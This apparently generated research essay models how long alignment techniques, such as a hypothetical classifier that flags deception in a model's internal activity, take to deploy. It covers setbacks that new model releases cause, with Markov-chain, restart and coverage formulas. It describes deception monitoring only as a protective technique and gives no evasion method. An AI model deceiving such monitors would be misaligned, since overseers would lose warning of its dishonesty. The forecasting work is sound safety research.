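# Modeling obsolescence and backward transitions in time-to-deployment estimates for alignment research

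## Stage-by-stage estimates and their assumption that progress is never lost

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as intended, or for checking that it does. Examples include training a model on human ratings of its answers and monitoring its written reasoning for signs of cheating. Such techniques usually start as research ideas, and they protect nobody until a developer gets them working in a model that people use. How long that takes matters to anyone who plans or funds safety research, especially if much more capable systems are only a few years off.

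The usual way to forecast time to deployment is a stage-gate estimate, which splits development into stages and gives each a duration and a chance of passing. This method works tolerably well for aircraft parts and drugs, but it assumes that a stage, once passed, stays passed. That may not hold for alignment techniques, because AI developers keep replacing the models on which the techniques passed their tests. The sections below build an estimate without that assumption. They use standard results, credited where they appear, but the combination and the worked numbers are new.

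### From idea to use

One hypothetical example is a classifier that monitors a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is being deceptive. It would go through four stages before it is used, which simplify any real team's process.

In the concept stage, researchers work out what signal they expect to find and why it should be there. In the proof-of-principle stage, they train a small model to lie on command and show that the classifier catches the lies. Next, they run agreed tests on a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, to measure how many deceptions the classifier catches and how many false alarms it raises. If the results are good enough, the technique is validated on that model. In the last stage, engineers connect the classifier to the system that serves users, decide what should happen after an alarm, and switch it on. The technique is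 now deployed, meaning that it is validated on the developer's current model and in use there.

The word "current" matters in that definition because a validation result applies to a technique and a model together. The classifier was trained on one network, and the developer's next network may represent deception differently. Quick retraining may fix this, or the signal may be gone, but in either case the existing test results apply only to the old model.

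### Adding the times and multiplying the chances

Stage-gate estimates come from two traditions. One is engineering, which uses technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed to describe a technology's maturity. Level 1 means that someone has observed and reported the basic principles, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked in real missions. An analyst can estimate how long a new technology will take to reach level 9 by adding up the time past technologies took to move through each remaining level.

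The other half, attrition, comes from drug development. A candidate drug goes through laboratory and animal work, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review, and most candidates fail at one of these stages. Analysts calculate the share of past candidates that passed each phase, then multiply the shares to get the chance that a new candidate reaches patients.

With durations t₁ to t₄ and chances of passing p₁ to p₄, the forward-only calculation for four stages is

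T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four stages takes three months, the technique deploys after 12 months. If each stage also has an 80% chance of success, P is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a laboratory would have to start roughly two and a half techniques for each one it deploys. These round numbers are illustrative, but the 12 months will serve as the baseline for everything that follows.

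T is the time for a technique that passes every stage, and each p must be the chance of passing a stage among techniques that reached it. Average stage times add up to the average for the whole path, however uncertain they are, but medians generally do not. Suppose each of four stages has a constant daily chance of finishing and takes three months on average. The median for each stage is then about 2.1 months, and the four medians add up to 8.3 months, but the median for the whole path is about 11. Development times tend to be skewed in this way, with many short ones and a few very long ones, so an analyst who adds up "typical" stage times will underestimate the total even without setbacks.

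Neither formula has a term for going backwards. Suppose the classifier passes validation in month nine and the developer releases a new model in month ten. In the calculation, nothing happens. The technique is still three-quarters of the way there, and it "deploys" in month 12 on a model that nobody has tested it on. Drug attrition has the same structure, but the assumption is usually safer there, because human biology does not change much between a phase II trial and a phase III trial. (A fast-changing virus is another matter, and a later section takes up that case.)

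### How readiness models rule out setbacks

*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) makes explicit the assumption that progress is never lost. The paper reviews forecasting models and sorts them by the strength of their assumptions, which are often unstated. The weakest assumption, which all the stronger ones build on, is that technology readiness levels (TRLs) mark consecutive points of progress, and it rests on two properties of the scale. The scale is "complete" if every technology is at some defined level at all times and goes through all eight transitions between level 1 and level 9. It is "monotonic" if technologies always go through those transitions in the same increasing order.

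If technologies never fall back to a lower level, a project at level 6 no longer faces the risks of the lower levels, only those of the transitions from 6 to 9. El-Khoury and Kenley explain that the US Congress's audit office relied on this reasoning in 1999, when it recommended that new technologies reach at least level 7 before engineering and manufacturing development begins.

El-Khoury and Kenley tested the idea that risk drops as a technology moves up the levels, using NASA records to measure how widely the remaining development time varies at each level. The standard deviation is more than ten years up to level 5 and falls to 5.6 at level 6. Nearly all of the fall comes from one technology, the tiltrotor used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without the tiltrotor, the data in their table give a standard deviation of about 4.6 years at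 level 5 and 4.4 at level 6. A project with fewer steps ahead still has fewer things left to go wrong, provided that it never has to repeat a step.

These records probably could not have revealed a repeated step. They cover 19 aeronautical technologies, all at least partly successful, with 12 reaching level 9 and the other seven reaching level 6. The sample therefore excludes any technology that lost ground and never recovered it. A technology that did recover would be hard to recognise, because the table gives a single duration for each transition. If a component reached level 5, failed in a new airframe, went back to the laboratory and climbed again, the table would show one slow step. The durations also come from retrospective interviews, and the researchers smoothed over the places where people could not remember exact times.

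El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that the selection bias prevents them from forecasting whether a programme will be terminated. They also see an advantage in it, since they don't have to model unpredictable outside events such as budget cuts and changes in requirements. That choice is fair for aircraft parts, but for alignment techniques it leaves out the most important kind of event, because every new frontier model changes the requirements.

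Their second dataset is much larger, at 582 US Army technologies, but it is no better for this purpose because it consists of projected dates from planning charts, and plans don't include setbacks.

The forward-only times seem to carry over from one field to another. In *It's All Rocket Science*, Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) compared NASA's transition times with those of US projects for stabilising nuclear materials and concluded that they were very similar. The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the nuclear projects used a different maturity scale and the team tried 33 ways of converting it, judging them by how well the converted times matched NASA's. Similar durations in two fields also do not show how often a project has to repeat a stage.

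### Switchbacks

Progress looks less orderly in studies that follow one technology closely. Szajnfarber and Weigel (2010), in *Innovation Pathways in Bureaucratic Organizations*, traced an infrared sensor from its first demonstration in the late 1980s to 2008, when NASA chose it for a Landsat earth-observation satellite. According to the report on a research contract that ended in 2002, the work took the sensor from level 2 to level 6. The report on the next contract lists the sensor as starting at level 2 and reaching level 5.

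Szajnfarber and Weigel attribute this to flexible definitions of the levels, and the second contract did produce different hardware, so the two reports are weak evidence of lost progress. Stronger evidence is that after both contracts finished, the sensor went back to a six-month, $100,000 award of a kind meant for early concepts. They conclude that maturity does not always rise. Their broader study, *Patterns of Innovation at NASA* (2011), based on more than 100 hours of interviews, observes that the stage-gate view "implicitly assumes" steady progress and that actual projects do not follow it. It also found that how long a half-finished technology can survive on the shelf depends as much on whether its team stays together as on how fast the technology goes out of date.

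These reversals are known as switchbacks, and Szajnfarber (2014), in *Managing Innovation in Architecturally Hierarchical Systems*, identifies three causes. Fitting a component into a larger system exposes gaps that somebody has to go back and fill. Technologists present their work as early-stage research to survive a funding shortfall. Teams return to known problems while they wait to learn which mission, if any, will carry their technology. The alignment case differs somewhat from all three, because the technique may be sound while the model it is applied to changes.

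Machine learning has its own version of the scale, and this one has switchbacks built in. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, define ten levels, from 0 to 9. Level 2 is proof of principle, which takes place in simulated settings that closely match real ones. Level 7 is integration into existing production systems, and level 9 is deployment. They allow for three kinds of return to a lower level:

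- A discovery switchback happens when integration reveals a technical gap, for example when a component at level 4 has to go back to level 2.
- A review switchback is a decision by the reviewers at the end of a stage, and often has more to do with business needs and timing than with technical trouble. Moves from level 6 or 7 back to level 4 are common.
- An embedded switchback is a return path that the process lays down in advance, such as the one from level 9 to level 4.

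In a switchback, a technology loses its level and has to meet the requirements and pass the reviews again. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. If a model and its deception classifier count as a single system, replacing the model is such a change.

Lavin and colleagues describe a case that comes fairly close to this. A product for spotting defects in manufactured parts had been deployed, but the data differed enough between sites to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The method still worked in principle, but its calibration did not carry over, so the team used the path from level 9 back to level 4.

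So the framework has the right structure, but Lavin and colleagues do not estimate how often switchbacks happen or how many months they add. Without those two numbers, a forecaster cannot calculate the delay. The paper does suggest that organisations analyse the time spent at each level and the most frequent cycles, which is the information needed.

### Research that loses value gradually

The other partial exception has a rate but a different structure. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how fast funders should spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. Their model treats safety research as a stock that spending builds up and time wears down. With their preferred settings, and with the letters changed to avoid a clash with the symbols used below, the equation is

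dS/dt = x^0.3 − δS

where S is the stock of research, x is yearly spending on research, and δ is the depreciation rate. The exponent 0.3 builds in diminishing returns: doubling the spending produces only about 1.23 times as much new research.

The appendix gives δ as 0.03 a year, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.2. At 0.03, the stock takes about 23 years to lose half its value, which is very slow by the standards of AI. One thought experiment offered in support is to guess how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived only in 2050. The post's guess is between 1% and 30%, which over 28 years works out at a rate between 0.04 and 0.16 a year (the post divides by 38 years, apparently by mistake). The chosen value is therefore a little below even the slow end of that range, though it covers all safety research and not only work on language models. These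 estimates deserve little weight, since Cook, who supplied them, acknowledges that some got about five minutes' thought.

A second model in the same appendix is more relevant here. It includes a stock of "direct work", which includes putting safety ideas into current systems. This stock depreciates at a rate of 0.5 a year, leaving about 61% after one year and 37% after two. Cook and Corlouer therefore assume that knowledge lasts for decades, while its application to particular systems mostly wears out within two years. That distinction seems right, even if the exact figures are not.

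Smooth depreciation, even at the faster rate, differs from the way a validation is lost. Under smooth depreciation, a technique would be 96% as good after one month and 92% after two, and a little extra spending could restore it at any point. A validation holds in full until the developer changes the model, and then it may fail all at once. If it does, the developer can't rely on the technique at all until someone repeats the tests, which takes time.

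The two pictures agree on averages. If 100 techniques each face a constant, independent loss rate of 0.5 a year, about 61 will get through the first year without a loss, as on the smooth curve. A funder with a large portfolio can therefore reasonably use the curve. It is unsuitable for predicting when one particular technique will be working on the current model, because a single technique either suffers a loss or doesn't.

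### Terms for a model with setbacks

The forward-only calculation omits fall-backs, or backward transitions, in which a technique returns to an earlier stage because the developer has replaced or changed the model on which it passed its tests. Six terms describe how often fall-backs happen and what setbacks they cause.

- Generation length (G) is the time from one model release to the next at the same developer.
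- Revalidation time (R) is the time needed to validate an existing technique on a new model. It does not include the original research.
- Invalidation probability (q) is the chance that a given release makes an earlier validation unreliable. At q = 0 every validation survives every release, and at q = 1 none ever does.
- Fall-back rate (λ) is the average number of fall-backs per month, equal to q divided by G. If a developer releases a model every six months and half of the releases undo the validation, λ is 0.5/6, or about 0.083 a month, which is one fall-back a year.
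- Carry-over is the part of earlier work that still counts after a new model arrives. The idea behind the deception classifier may survive when its test results do not, in which case the technique falls back to the validation stage and not to the very beginning.
- Coverage is the share of time during which the technique is validated on the current model and in use. A technique that meets both conditions for nine months of a year has a coverage of 75% for that year.

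A forward-only estimate doesn't need the last of these, because it ends at deployment and treats the technique as permanent from then on. If a technique can fall back to an earlier stage, the date of first deployment no longer determines the share of time with working protection, and a technique can do well on one and badly on the other.

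## Theory: adding a rate at which validated techniques fall back

A Markov chain is a process whose next step depends only on its present stage, not on how or when it got there. It is about the simplest model in which a technique can move backward. Suppose a technique has to pass n stages before it deploys. In each stage, either the team finishes the stage, which takes m months on average, or the developer releases a model that undoes earlier work and the technique moves back. Fall-backs occur at random at rate λ. The chance of a fall-back in the coming week is always the same, and so is the chance of finishing the current stage.

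Neither assumption is quite right. Developers release models more regularly than the chain assumes (see the next section), and no team finishes a validation on its first day. The chain also assumes that a repeated stage takes as long on average as it did the first time, although a team may well be faster, and it leaves out techniques that fail a stage permanently. These simplifications give a short formula for every answer, and it is fairly easy to see whether each assumption raises or lowers the result.

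### When every fall-back means starting again

We start with the worst case, in which a new model sends the technique back to the concept stage, and derive the expected wait in three steps.

Each stage is a race between finishing, which happens at a rate of 1/m a month, and falling back, which happens at a rate of λ. The chance that finishing comes first is its share of the combined rate:

(1/m) / (1/m + λ) = 1/(1 + λm)

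If stages take three months and fall-backs come every three months on average, this is a coin toss.

To deploy, the technique has to win n of these races in a row. Call the chance of that c:

c = 1/(1 + λm)^n

Four coin tosses in a row come up heads one time in 16, so the technique needs 16 attempts on average, 15 of which end in a fall-back. In general, the average number of fall-backs before deployment is 1/c − 1, or (1 + λm)^n − 1.

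The last step turns this count into months. Fall-backs arrive at λ a month, so an average wait of W months contains λW of them on average. Setting the two counts equal and dividing by λ gives

W = ((1 + λm)^n − 1)/λ

In the coin-toss case, that is 15 fall-backs at three-month intervals, or 45 months. The forward-only estimate for the same four stages was 12.

When fall-backs occur every 12 months on average, the wait is about 17 months. It rises to 24 months when they occur every six months and to 76 when they occur every two. The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast as fall-backs become more frequent. Shortening the average interval between them from 12 months to six adds seven months to the wait, but shortening it from three months to two adds 31.

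The number of attempts a technique needs depends only on the product λm, the length of a stage relative to the gap between fall-backs. If research and releases both become twice as fast, the wait halves. If only one changes, the wait changes disproportionately. With fall-backs every six months, doubling the stage length from three months to six raises the wait from 24 months to 90, whereas a forward-only estimate would rise from 12 to 24.

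Fall-backs also make the wait much harder to predict. Without them, the four stages take an average of 12 months, with a standard deviation of six. In the coin-toss case, the mean is 45 months and the standard deviation about 41, so a wait of one year or eight years would not be surprising. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, prove that such a wide spread is typical. Whatever the original task, the distribution of the total time approaches an exponential, whose standard deviation equals its mean, as the chance of getting through in one attempt shrinks.

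### Carry-over

A new model will rarely erase all of a technique's progress. If each fall-back instead moves a technique back one stage, for example from stage 4 to the start of stage 3, the chain becomes a birth-and-death process, which moves up or down one step at a time. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives the method for finding its average passage times.

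Let U₁ be the average time needed to get from stage 1 to stage 2, U₂ the time from stage 2 to stage 3, and so on. In stage 1 there is nowhere to fall, so U₁ = m. A later stage i also needs m months of work on average. During those months λm fall-backs arrive on average, and after each one the technique has to climb back from stage i − 1. So

Uᵢ = m + λm × Uᵢ₋₁

In the coin-toss case, λm is 1, and the four stages take 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, a total of 30 months. The general formula for the total time across four stages is m(4 + 3λm + 2(λm)² + (λm)³).

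A third version probably fits the deception classifier best. In this version, the concept and the small-model demonstration survive every release, and a fall-back returns the technique to the start of validation. The first two stages then take their usual 2m months, and the full-return formula applies to the other two with n = 2. The total is 4m + λm² months.

The table gives the expected months to first deployment for four three-month stages under each version.

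| Average gap between fall-backs | Back to the start | Back one stage | Back to the start of validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall-backs | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 months | 17.3 | 14.7 | 12.8 |
| 6 months | 24.4 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| 3 months | 45.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 months | 76.1 | 49.1 | 16.5 |

The values in the last column barely change. The exponent in the full-return formula counts the stages that a new model puts at risk, so protecting two of the four cuts the delay by far more than half. At a three-month gap, the delay beyond the original 12 months drops from 33 months to three. A forecaster's error about carry-over can therefore easily matter more than an error about how often models come out.

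*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic illustration of how fallback slows progress. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses a few parts at most when the phone rings. If each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding a part, Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora.

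That figure is about double the correct value, though the error doesn't affect the moral. A step-by-step version of the formula above gives roughly 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of just under 2,000. Simon's shortcut counted five parts' worth of time for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten of those attempts succeed and take the time of all ten parts. The totals in Growney (1981), *Planning for Interruptions*, also imply a ratio of about 2,000.

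Hora's method takes 1,110 joins per watch instead of 1,000. Growney points out that he must also have spent time designing the watch that way before the story starts. In her own example, an executive needs three uninterrupted hours to write a report, but the phone rings every half hour. By Growney's formula, the executive would lose about 740 hours to interruptions. If she first spends a quiet hour splitting the report into six half-hour pieces that she can write separately, she loses only about three and a half hours. An alignment team does the same kind of preparation when it writes a test suite that runs on any model, or a recipe for retraining the classifier on a new network, which delays the first deployment a little but protects every later one.

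As a rule of thumb, Growney also advises against attempting an undivided task that takes longer than the average gap between interruptions. A technique that needs 12 more months of work, and carries over no progress when it falls back, is at that limit if fall-backs come once a year on average.

Computer scientists study the same choice under the names restart and checkpointing, which *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) compares. After a failure, a restarted program begins again, while a checkpointed one resumes from its last saved state. Saving takes time, so a program can checkpoint too often as well as too rarely. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) proves that when failures arrive at a constant rate, the best plan is to divide the work into equal chunks and save after each. The comparison is limited because an alignment team,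 unlike a programmer choosing what a checkpoint preserves, finds out what survived only after the new model arrives.

### Other distributions of work time

The formulas so far depend on a constant chance of finishing each stage. The literature on tasks interrupted by resets has a result that does without it. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, show that for any distribution of work times and any distribution of times between resets, the expected total is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds. When resets arrive at a constant rate, this reduces to

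W = (1 − c)/(λc), where c is the average of e^(−λT)

T is the time the whole task would take without interruption, and e^(−λT) is the chance that no reset arrives in that time. The derivation is the same as before, because only its first step used the stages. Wang and Lu stress that two tasks with quite different work times have the same expected wait if they share the same c. For n stages with constant finishing chances, c is 1/(1 + λm)^n, which gives the earlier formula.

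Now suppose that the work takes exactly 12 months every time. Then c is e^(−12λ), and the expected waits are much longer:

- With a fall-back every 12 months on average, the wait is about 21 months, against 17 in the table.
- With one every six months, it is 38 months, against 24.
- With one every three months, it is 161 months, against 45.
- With one every two months, it is 805 months, or 67 years, against 76 months.

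Fixed work times are the worst case for a given average. If work times vary, some attempts are short enough to finish between two fall-backs, and one success is enough. With fixed times, every attempt needs a full 12 months without a fall-back. Real work times vary, but every test takes some minimum time, so the table's first column is probably too optimistic for techniques with no carry-over. The effect grows from small to very large as fall-backs become more frequent. If carry-over leaves only the last six months of work at risk, the 161-month forecast still drops to 25 months.

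The other extreme is a task with one stage and a constant chance of finishing. Setting n = 1 gives W = ((1 + λm) − 1)/λ = m, so resets don't increase W, however often they happen.

A reset lengthens the wait only if it destroys progress. A team that tries an unrelated idea every day, each with the same small chance of working, is no nearer to success after a hundred failures than when it started. If a new model forces it to start over, it loses only its list of failures. Likewise, progress in the four-stage chain consists entirely of completed stages, so a reset that discarded only the unfinished work of the current stage would leave the wait at 12 months. If each stage instead took a fixed three months, such resets would lengthen the wait, but only to about 21 months if they came three months apart on average.

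### When a reset helps

Resets can even shorten the wait. *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni, 2021) explains why with an old puzzle about buses. When the gaps between buses vary, a passenger who arrives at a random moment waits on average more than half the average gap, because that moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps vary enough, the average wait can exceed the whole average gap.

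A reset that arrives at a random moment is like the passenger. It tends to hit attempts that are taking unusually long. Whether it helps depends on which is longer on average, the time the interrupted attempt still needed or the time a fresh attempt takes. Pal and colleagues show that the average time still needed is

(average work time / 2) × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the work time divided by its average. If CV is above 1, the old attempt had longer to go than a new one, and occasional resets shorten the wait. Below 1, they lengthen it. The single memoryless stage has a CV of exactly 1, which is why it breaks even.

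Four three-month stages have a CV of 0.5. An attempt interrupted at random still needed 7.5 months on average, and a fresh one needs 12, so each fall-back costs about 4.5 months when fall-backs are rare. The criterion settles only the rare case. As Pal and colleagues note, some tasks with a CV below 1 still gain from resets that are more frequent or better timed. For the four-stage chain with random fall-backs, the formula itself rules this out, since multiplying it out gives

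W = 12 + 54λ + 108λ² + 81λ³

and every added term is positive.

Resets do help if, for example, nine attempts in ten take three months and the tenth gets stuck and takes 93. The average is still 12 months, but the CV is 2.25. The expected wait drops to about five months if fall-backs come every 12 or every six months on average, and to about eight if they come every two. An attempt may get stuck because the classifier's team picked an internal signal that is very hard to read in one particular network, in which case moving to the next network would remove the difficulty.

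The catch is that every restart has to be a fresh draw, with a new nine-in-ten chance of the quick route. That holds if the trouble lies in the match between the technique and one model. If it lies in the technique, a new model frees nobody. Suppose that one technique in ten always takes 93 months, on any model, and the other nine always take three. The average work time is 12 months, as before. With yearly fall-backs and no carry-over, however, the average wait is now about 2,800 months, nearly all of it from the slow tenth, which almost never gets 93 months without interruption. (If some techniques can never work, the average is infinite, a case for a later section.)

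So with the same spread of work times, fall-backs can either speed up deployment or severely delay it. A forecaster cannot determine which from records of how long past techniques took, unless the records also show whether a technique that stalled on one model moved quickly on the next. Without such evidence, it seems safer to assume that new models delay deployment.

Restarting also takes time, for example to get access to the new model and rebuild the tools around it. Pal and colleagues show that this delay raises the threshold, so CV² has to exceed 1 plus twice the ratio of the restart delay to the average work time. With a three-month delay and 12 months of work, CV has to be above about 1.22. The stalled-classifier example is well above this threshold, but a path of several similar stages is well below it.

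### Rework in engineering projects

Engineers have used this mathematics for decades, because designing one part of a product often forces them to redo another. In *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design* (1997), Smith and Eppinger gave each design task a fixed duration and a probability of being repeated, then calculated the expected length of the project and suggested an order of tasks to shorten it.

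*Projects With Sequential Iteration*, by Banerjee, Carrillo and Paul, illustrates the calculation with two tasks. Task 1 takes three units of time and task 2 takes four, so the project would take seven units without rework. Finishing task 2 forces a repeat of task 1 with a probability of 0.6, and repeating task 1 forces a repeat of task 2 with a probability of 0.4. The expected duration is 10.6 units if the team starts with task 1 and 10.1 if it starts with task 2. Banerjee and colleagues prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

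Others have extended the approach. *An analytical approach to estimate the expected duration* adds tasks that run in parallel and notes that most work on such projects relies on simulation because few exact methods exist. Ji's doctoral thesis (2019) applies an absorbing Markov chain, which has a final state that nothing leaves, to the hours a construction company spends redoing faulty pipe welds.

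These models differ from the fall-back model in what triggers a repeat. In a rework model, finishing one task reveals a problem in another, so the number of repeats doesn't depend on how long the tasks take. If every task takes twice as long, so does the project. Fall-backs happen on the developer's schedule, so a slower project has more of them. A manager used to rework models would therefore underestimate how much a slow validation stage delays deployment.

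Rework can also become uncontrolled. Schlick and Demissie (2011), in *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity*, describe "design churn", in which teams keep triggering revisions in each other's work and the project alternates between being ahead of and behind schedule. They quote a manager at a carmaker: "We just churn and chase our tails". A team whose technique keeps falling back would have much the same experience, but the cause would lie outside the team, so better coordination wouldn't stop it.

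### Coverage after the first deployment

Up to this point deployment has been final, but a deployed technique can fall back like any other. Suppose that fall-backs go on arriving at the rate λ and that each one sends the technique to the start. It then alternates between working spells, which last 1/λ months on average, and gaps, which last W months. Coverage is the working share of the whole cycle:

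coverage = (1/λ) / (1/λ + W) = 1/(1 + λW) = 1/(1 + λm)^n

The chance that the technique is in use today equals c, the chance that a single attempt finishes without a fall-back. This is because the technique is in use exactly when enough time has passed since the last fall-back to finish all the work. The argument holds for any distribution of work times if c is defined as the average of e^(−λT).

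For four three-month stages with a full return, coverage is 41% when fall-backs come every 12 months on average, 20% when they come every six, 6% when they come every three, and under 3% when they come every two. With fall-backs every six months, the technique first deploys after about two years, works for six months on average, and is then out of use for about another two years.

Carry-over raises these figures in both partial versions. In the one-stage version, a fall-back sends the technique back one stage, and coverage is 1/(1 + λm + (λm)² + (λm)³ + (λm)⁴). In the validation version, a fall-back returns it to the start of validation, and coverage is 1/(1 + λm)². With a fall-back every 12 months, coverage is 75% in the one-stage version and 64% in the validation version, even though the validation version reached its first deployment sooner. Before deployment, the validation version benefits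 because its early stages cannot be lost. After deployment, it must repeat two stages for each fall-back, while the one-stage version usually repeats only one. With a fall-back every three months, repeated losses accumulate in the one-stage version, and its coverage drops to 20%, compared with 25% for the validation version.

Having several techniques helps less than these percentages suggest, because their gaps won't be independent. One release can break all of them on the same day. If the gaps were independent, a developer with five techniques at 20% coverage each would have at least one working technique about two-thirds of the time. If every release broke all five, and each then took the same fixed time to restore, five techniques would give no more coverage than one.

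## Theory: revalidation time against the length of a model generation

Random fall-backs can come a week or years apart, but developers release models more regularly. Suppose instead that a developer releases a new model exactly every G months, that every release undoes the validation (q = 1), and that the team can start revalidating only on release day. The original research still applies, so the technique needs only R months of tests and adjustments on each new model. It is ever in use only if R is shorter than G.

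### When revalidation always takes the same time

If R is fixed and shorter than G, the technique is out of use for the first R months of each generation and in use for the rest, so

coverage = 1 − R/G

If the revalidation time R is at least the generation length G, the next model always arrives by the time the tests finish, and the technique never deploys. With R at three months, coverage is 50% for six-month generations, 25% for four-month generations, and zero for generations of three months or less.

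Coverage falls gradually as the average spacing shrinks if releases come at random. By the previous section's formula, coverage is e^(−R/G) for a fixed R and an average spacing of G. With R still at three months, that is 37% for an average spacing of three months and 22% for two. Some gaps are still long enough for the team to finish, whereas on a perfectly regular schedule no gap is longer than the average.

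Mathematicians differ on whether a task that finishes just as the timer runs out, which here means R = G, counts as complete. *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (Eliazar and Reuveni, 2020) counts it as complete, while *The Pólya and Sisyphus lattice random walks with resetting* (Lauber Bonomo and Pal, 2021) requires the task to finish strictly earlier. The stricter rule fits better here because a technique validated on the day its model is replaced provides no protection, though coverage is zero under either rule.

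As with random fall-backs, coverage depends only on the ratio of R to G. When R = 3 and G = 6, coverage is 50%. Halving R alone raises it to 75%, and halving G alone lowers it to zero.

### When revalidation time varies

Now let R vary from one model to the next, with a fresh draw each time, and let p be the chance that R is shorter than G. Each generation gives the team one attempt. The attempt lasts R months if it succeeds and G months if the next release cuts it off, which is min(R, G) in either case. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the team faces the same expected wait W all over again. So, writing E[...] for an average,

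W = E[min(R, G)] + (1 − p)W

and therefore

W = E[min(R, G)]/p

This is Pal and Reuveni's rule from the previous section, applied to a fixed interval. Coverage is simpler. In every generation the technique is out of use for min(R, G) months, so

coverage = 1 − E[min(R, G)]/G

Suppose revalidation takes two months on half of all models and four months on the other half, and releases come every three months. Then p is 1/2 and attempts last 2.5 months on average, so the expected wait is five months. The technique works for the last month of half of all generations, so coverage is 17%. The average R equals G, so if R were fixed at that average, the technique would never be deployed.

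A more realistic R would have a wider spread. Suppose revalidation has four steps, such as getting access, retraining the classifier, running the tests and reviewing the results. Each step has a constant chance of finishing at any moment and takes about three weeks on average, so the total averages three months. The table gives the results for this R, counting the wait from a release, and compares them with results for random releases with the same average spacing.

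| G (months) | Chance of finishing in time (p) | Wait, regular releases (months) | Wait, random releases (months) | Coverage, regular | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 51% | 62% |
| 3 | 57% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 28% | 6.6 | 5.1 | 8% | 28% |
| 1 | 5% | 21 | 8.4 | 1% | 11% |

With regular releases, shortening G from six months to three adds about a month to the expected wait, while shortening it from two months to one adds almost 15 months. The expected wait is always finite because the four random steps occasionally all go quickly, but once G is well below the average R, the team has to wait for one of those rare cases.

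The steepness comes from the number of steps. Eliazar and Reuveni analyse it through the hazard rate, the chance that unfinished work finishes in the next instant. For a four-step task, this rate starts at zero because four steps can't be completed instantly. It rises as the steps get done, passing its break-even value of one-third a month after about 1.7 months. A one-month generation therefore ends while the rate is still low, and the team has to start again from the first step, where the rate is zero. For very short generations, each halving of G cuts p by a factor of nearly 16 and multiplies the wait by nearly eight. When G is half a month, the expected wait is about 103 months.

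If revalidation had only one step, regular releases would leave the wait at three months in every row, just as random ones do. Coverage would still fall, from 57% with releases six months apart to 15% with releases one month apart. A forecast of the first deployment date could therefore give no sign that the technique would be out of use for most of each year.

The bottom row of the table is probably too optimistic. In it, a lucky team can finish everything in under a month, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. Those four weeks don't include time to fix any faults the tests reveal, so a monthly schedule would leave at most a couple of days of coverage.

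The column for p also gives the chance that the technique is working on a model of a given age, since this equals the chance that revalidation takes less time than that. It is 5% when the model is one month old, 28% at two months and 57% at three. With three-month generations, 43% of models never get the technique, and the others have it for roughly their last month. Because coverage always comes at the end of a generation, the unprotected time includes all the first weeks after a release, when people know least about the model. A coverage of 20% may therefore be less tolerable than if it were spread evenly over each model's life.

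### Regular and random releases

The two wait columns in the table cross at a spacing of about 2.9 months. Regular releases give the shorter wait when G is above that, and random releases do when it is below. When G is six months, a regular schedule guarantees the team six months, which is nearly always enough, whereas 39% of random gaps with the same average are shorter than three months. When G is one month, no regular gap exceeds a month, but 5% of random gaps exceed three months, and those gaps account for much of the deployment that happens.

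For a given average spacing, irregular releases always give at least as much coverage as regular ones, whatever the distribution of R. A long gap adds its extra months to coverage in full, whereas a gap shorter than R cannot push coverage below zero. If R is fixed at three months and a developer releases four models a year at equal intervals, coverage is zero. If it releases the four a month apart and then waits nine months, coverage is six months in 12. A developer could thus raise coverage by bunching the same number of releases, though in this example users would get three models in a row with no validated technique.

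Pal and Reuveni proved that the best fixed restart interval is at least as good as any random scheme. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) shows that if a random scheme lengthens the average wait, some fixed interval lengthens it at least as much. Neither result compares a random scheme with a fixed interval of the same average length, which is why either can do better in the table.

Eliazar and Reuveni also identify tasks that restarts at fixed intervals shorten on average and restarts at random intervals lengthen. For example, if revalidation takes two months for 90% of models and ten months for the rest, it averages 2.8 months. Releases exactly three months apart cut off only the ten-month cases, which reduces the expected wait to 2.3 months. Releases at random intervals averaging three months also cut off some of the two-month cases, which raises the expected wait to 3.4 months.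 As before, the gain from fixed intervals requires that the slow revalidation be due to the particular model and not the technique.

Real release schedules fall somewhere between the two columns, and a later section measures where.

### Carrying a technique over unchecked

In the cases so far, every release undoes the validation. If some releases leave it intact, and the developer can tell which ones, R should be compared with the time between the releases that undo it. With R fixed at three months, releases every two months and q = 1/2, the next such release is at least four months away half the time. The technique can then be revalidated and used before that release, so the expected wait is five months and the coverage is 37.5%.

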